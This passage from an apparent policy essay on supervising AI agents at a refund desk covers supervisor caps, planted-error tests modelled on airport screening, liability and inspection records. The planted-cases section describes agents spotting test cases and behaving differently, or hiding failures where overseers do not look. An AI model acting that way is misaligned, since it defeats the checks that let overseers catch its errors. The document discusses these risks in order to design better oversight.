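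At many airports, a screener who scores below the minimum has to retrain and pass a test before returning to the X-ray screen. Mitchell and colleagues, who propose planting errors in agents' output, suggest responding to a low score with a break, a move to other work or retraining. The rule proposed here would instead lower the supervisor's load, an extension of these methods that nobody appears to have tested on supervisors of agents.

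There is some reason to think a lower load could help. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss research centre, reports a study of planted threats in which screeners' performance fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. The EU lets screeners inspect images for only 20 minutes at a time, though *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* notes that little is known about how performance changes during a session. But a supervisor may miss errors because they lack knowledge rather than time. If the catch rate doesn't recover at the lower load, the employer should train or replace the supervisor.

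### How many errors to plant

Suppose a good supervisor catches 90% of planted errors and a poor one catches 80%. With only 20 planted errors, chance can easily hide the difference. For each sample size, the table gives a passing threshold and shows how often the good supervisor would fail and the poor one would pass, assuming that one miss does not make another more likely.

| Planted errors | Load falls if the supervisor misses at least | Chance that a 90% supervisor loses load | Chance that an 80% supervisor keeps it |
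|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 4% | 63% |
| 50 | 9 | 6% | 31% |
| 100 | 16 | 4% | 13% |
| 200 | 28 | 4% | 1% |

About 100 planted errors are therefore enough for a reasonable decision about one supervisor. Comparing the same supervisor at two loads takes more, because both catch rates are uncertain. An employer would need about 200 planted errors at each load to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 90% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. At five errors a shift, testing both loads would take 80 shifts.

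Buser and colleagues also arrived at about 100, but for a different purpose. They measured reliability, the share of the differences between screeners' scores that reflects real differences in skill and not chance. About 100 planted threats gave a reliability of 0.7, provided the images were hard enough that screeners missed more than a tenth of them on average. A standard formula predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

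new reliability = *k* × old reliability ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × old reliability)

Buser and colleagues confirmed that airport scores follow this formula. They cite advice that a score with consequences for the person should have a reliability of at least 0.8 and ideally above 0.9. By the formula, a screener must see about 170 planted threats to reach 0.8 and about 390 to reach 0.9. The airport's screeners each saw an average of about 1,650 over the four years, or about 410 a year, so a year's work would usually be enough to reach 0.9.

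Testing the supervisor with planted errors would be harder at the refund desk, because its supervisor opens far fewer cases than an airport screener does images. The airport planted threats in 2.9% of its images. At that rate, the refund supervisor would see fewer than two planted errors a shift, and reaching 100 would take about 59 shifts, by which time the vendor might have updated the agents. Planting five a shift would be faster, but errors would then be about five times as common as usual in the supervisor's checks, which might make the supervisor more alert.

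### Recognising a planted case

Screeners told Riz à Porta and colleagues that they could recognize some planted threats by their position, such as a gun on top of a small purse, where no terrorist would hide it. They judged 65% of the images unrealistic when the system projected the threat onto loose items in a tray, compared with 8% when it used a bag.

Supervisors could spot false refund claims by similar signs, such as a customer with no earlier orders, a receipt that looks too clean, or the same mistake turning up every Tuesday. They could also warn one another. Under the EU rules, a system that showed whole false bags had to make it unlikely that a screener would see the same one twice within 12 months.

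Whole false bags have the advantage that staff can check them for realism beforehand, but they work only where the screener cannot see the real luggage. A refund supervisor never sees the customer, so whole false claims would suit the desk well, though each would need a plausible purchase history.

The agents might recognise planted cases too, for instance from a customer record created that morning. They could then handle the case with unusual care, or mark it in a way that alerted the supervisor. The shop can avoid this by inserting the error after the agents have finished and before the supervisor sees the claim. That would not work for testing a checking agent, which has to see the error.

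Agents should also have no access to the record of which planted errors each supervisor missed, and developers should not train on it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what an overseer will not inspect could keep its failures where nobody looks, and this record would help it make that prediction. Mitchell and colleagues also point out that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use for other purposes. According to Buser and colleagues, some airports already reward or penalise screeners for their scores. Employers who did this would give supervisors more reason to learn to recognise planted cases.

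### The case against caps

Some writers think limits on the agents themselves would do more than any ratio. Blycha and colleagues argue that agents act so fast and in such volume that they strain legal accountability even when one person oversees a single agent. If so, halving the number of agents per supervisor would not solve the problem.

They want the responsible person to write the limits in advance, and software to check every act against them before it takes effect. The software would refer an act to a person only when the written limits did not clearly allow or forbid it. They compare this to an investor setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. A trade within those prices is fairly the investor's own, even if the investor did not watch it happen.

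Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that such limits stop only what their writer thought of. In an example they take from the legal scholar Noam Kolt, an agent runs an online business profitably by dubious means. A maximum order value and a list of approved trading partners would not stop it from misleading customers about prices. At the refund desk, a £50 limit on automatic payments would prevent large wrongful refunds but not stop the agents from refusing valid claims.

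Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation of their design among the open questions. The company LexChip has filed a provisional patent application for the part that runs in hardware, so somebody may profit if governments adopt it. The design also includes something close to a cap on decisions per supervisor. The written mandate sets a rate of escalation, and if too many cases reach the responsible person, the software narrows the agents' powers or requires a second approver.

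Another complaint about caps is that an organisation can meet the number without supervising anything. According to Gaube and colleagues, effective oversight requires supervisors to have suitable knowledge, motivation and tools as well as time. Mitchell and colleagues add that the overseer should not benefit when the agent's work is approved. An organisation could meet a cap of 20 agents per supervisor while paying each supervisor a bonus for every claim settled, and an inspector who checked only the ratio would find nothing wrong.

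Liability is the other main alternative. If operators had to pay for all the harm their agents caused, they could choose their own ratios, and they know their work better than a regulator does. At the refund desk, a shop that bore its own losses would spend the extra half hour checking its £20,000 claims without being told, because this prevents about £1,000 in expected losses. When all the claims are for £20, the supervisor prevents about £131 of expected loss per shift and costs £200, so the shop would save money by having no supervisor. That may be sensible if nobody else is harmed.

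Often somebody other than the operator bears the loss. If a shop's agents refuse a customer's valid £20 claim, the customer is unlikely to sue, so the shop would not pay for the error and would have little reason to prevent it. A small company may also be unable to pay for a large loss, and a victim may be unable to show whose agent caused it. Under strict liability, the operator pays whether or not it was careless. Blycha and colleagues call this a live legal question, and argue that without a practical way to manage and insure the risk, strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all.

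### What a ceiling is still good for

The strongest practical argument for a crude ceiling is that it is easy to enforce. An inspector can see whether a handler has three dogs. An inspector checking a programme of planted errors would have to judge whether the errors were realistic, confirm that nobody had warned the supervisors and compare the results with the supervisors' load at the time. An inspector checking written limits on agents would have to read them and confirm that the software applied them to every act. Both checks require access to the operator's systems and people who understand them.

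Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that governing agents takes deep technical expertise and costly investment, which governments currently struggle to deliver, and that intermittent oversight does not give regulators suitable tools. Under a weak regulator, a performance test could become a form the employer fills in. A ceiling would at least rule out the most extreme ratios, but it is cheap to enforce only if inspectors can see the unit being counted, and dogs are easier to see than subagents.

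A ceiling also protects the supervisor's time, which the alternatives can use up. Every rule that requires a person's approval adds to that person's work. Checking every refund claim, for instance, would take more than three times as long as the supervisor has. A regulator could reasonably want both a limit on the supervisor's load, which makes missed errors less likely, and limits on what agents may do, which reduce the harm from the errors that are missed.

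### Records and inspection

Counting each unit requires different records, and the operator holds most of them. The table shows what an inspector could learn from others if the operator did not cooperate.

| What the rule limits | Records needed | Who holds them | What an inspector could check without the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents | Start and stop times of each instance, what started it, and its supervisor | Operator, and perhaps the model's vendor | Logins that outside services have issued, but not how many agents share them |
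| Tasks in progress | When each claim opened and closed, and when a person finished with it | Operator; customers know their own dates | Dates from a sample of customers |
| Actions per hour | Time and type of each action | Payment and email services for outward actions; operator for the rest | Number and timing of payments, but not lookups |
| Supervision minutes | Cases opened, time spent on each, and hours on duty | Operator | Supervisors' own accounts, and paid hours from payroll filings |
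| Exposure to harm | Amount and recipient of each payment, whether anybody reviewed it, and error rates from audits | Payment service for amounts; operator for the rest | Amounts, but not reviews or error rates |
| Catch rate | Planted errors, each supervisor's answers, and the load at the time | Operator or an independent tester | Results of the inspector's own test claims |

Outward actions are the easiest to verify. An inspector could combine the payment service's records with payroll filings. If a shop made 6,000 payments a day and employed two people who could have supervised them, each would have been responsible for 3,000, five times as many as at the refund desk. The inspector would then have reason to check that shop first, though the figure would not prove a breach, since most of the payments might be trivial.

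Blycha and colleagues propose a design that would extend this kind of check to other acts. When two organisations' agents deal with each other, each side's software would assess the act separately and record any disagreement. The operator could not alter the other side's copy. Work that stays inside one organisation, such as lookups and reviews, would still appear only in the operator's logs.

Supervision minutes are the hardest to verify, because a log cannot show whether anyone was reading the claim on the screen. The operator also decides how long to keep the log, unless the law sets a period. The EU's AI Act requires at least six months, but only for high-risk systems, while the airport rules required 12 months for individual results. An inspector who comes once a year would need the longer period.

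Covert tests don't rely on the operator's records. An inspector with legal authority could pose as a customer and submit claims that the shop should refuse. If the desk refused all of 300 such claims, it would probably pay fewer than 1% of claims like them. That would be evidence about the agents and the supervisor together, but little evidence about the supervisor alone, who might have seen only a few of the 300. Covert tests at airports also provide little evidence about individuals. Those that Buser and colleagues analysed averaged about two and a half per screener over four years.
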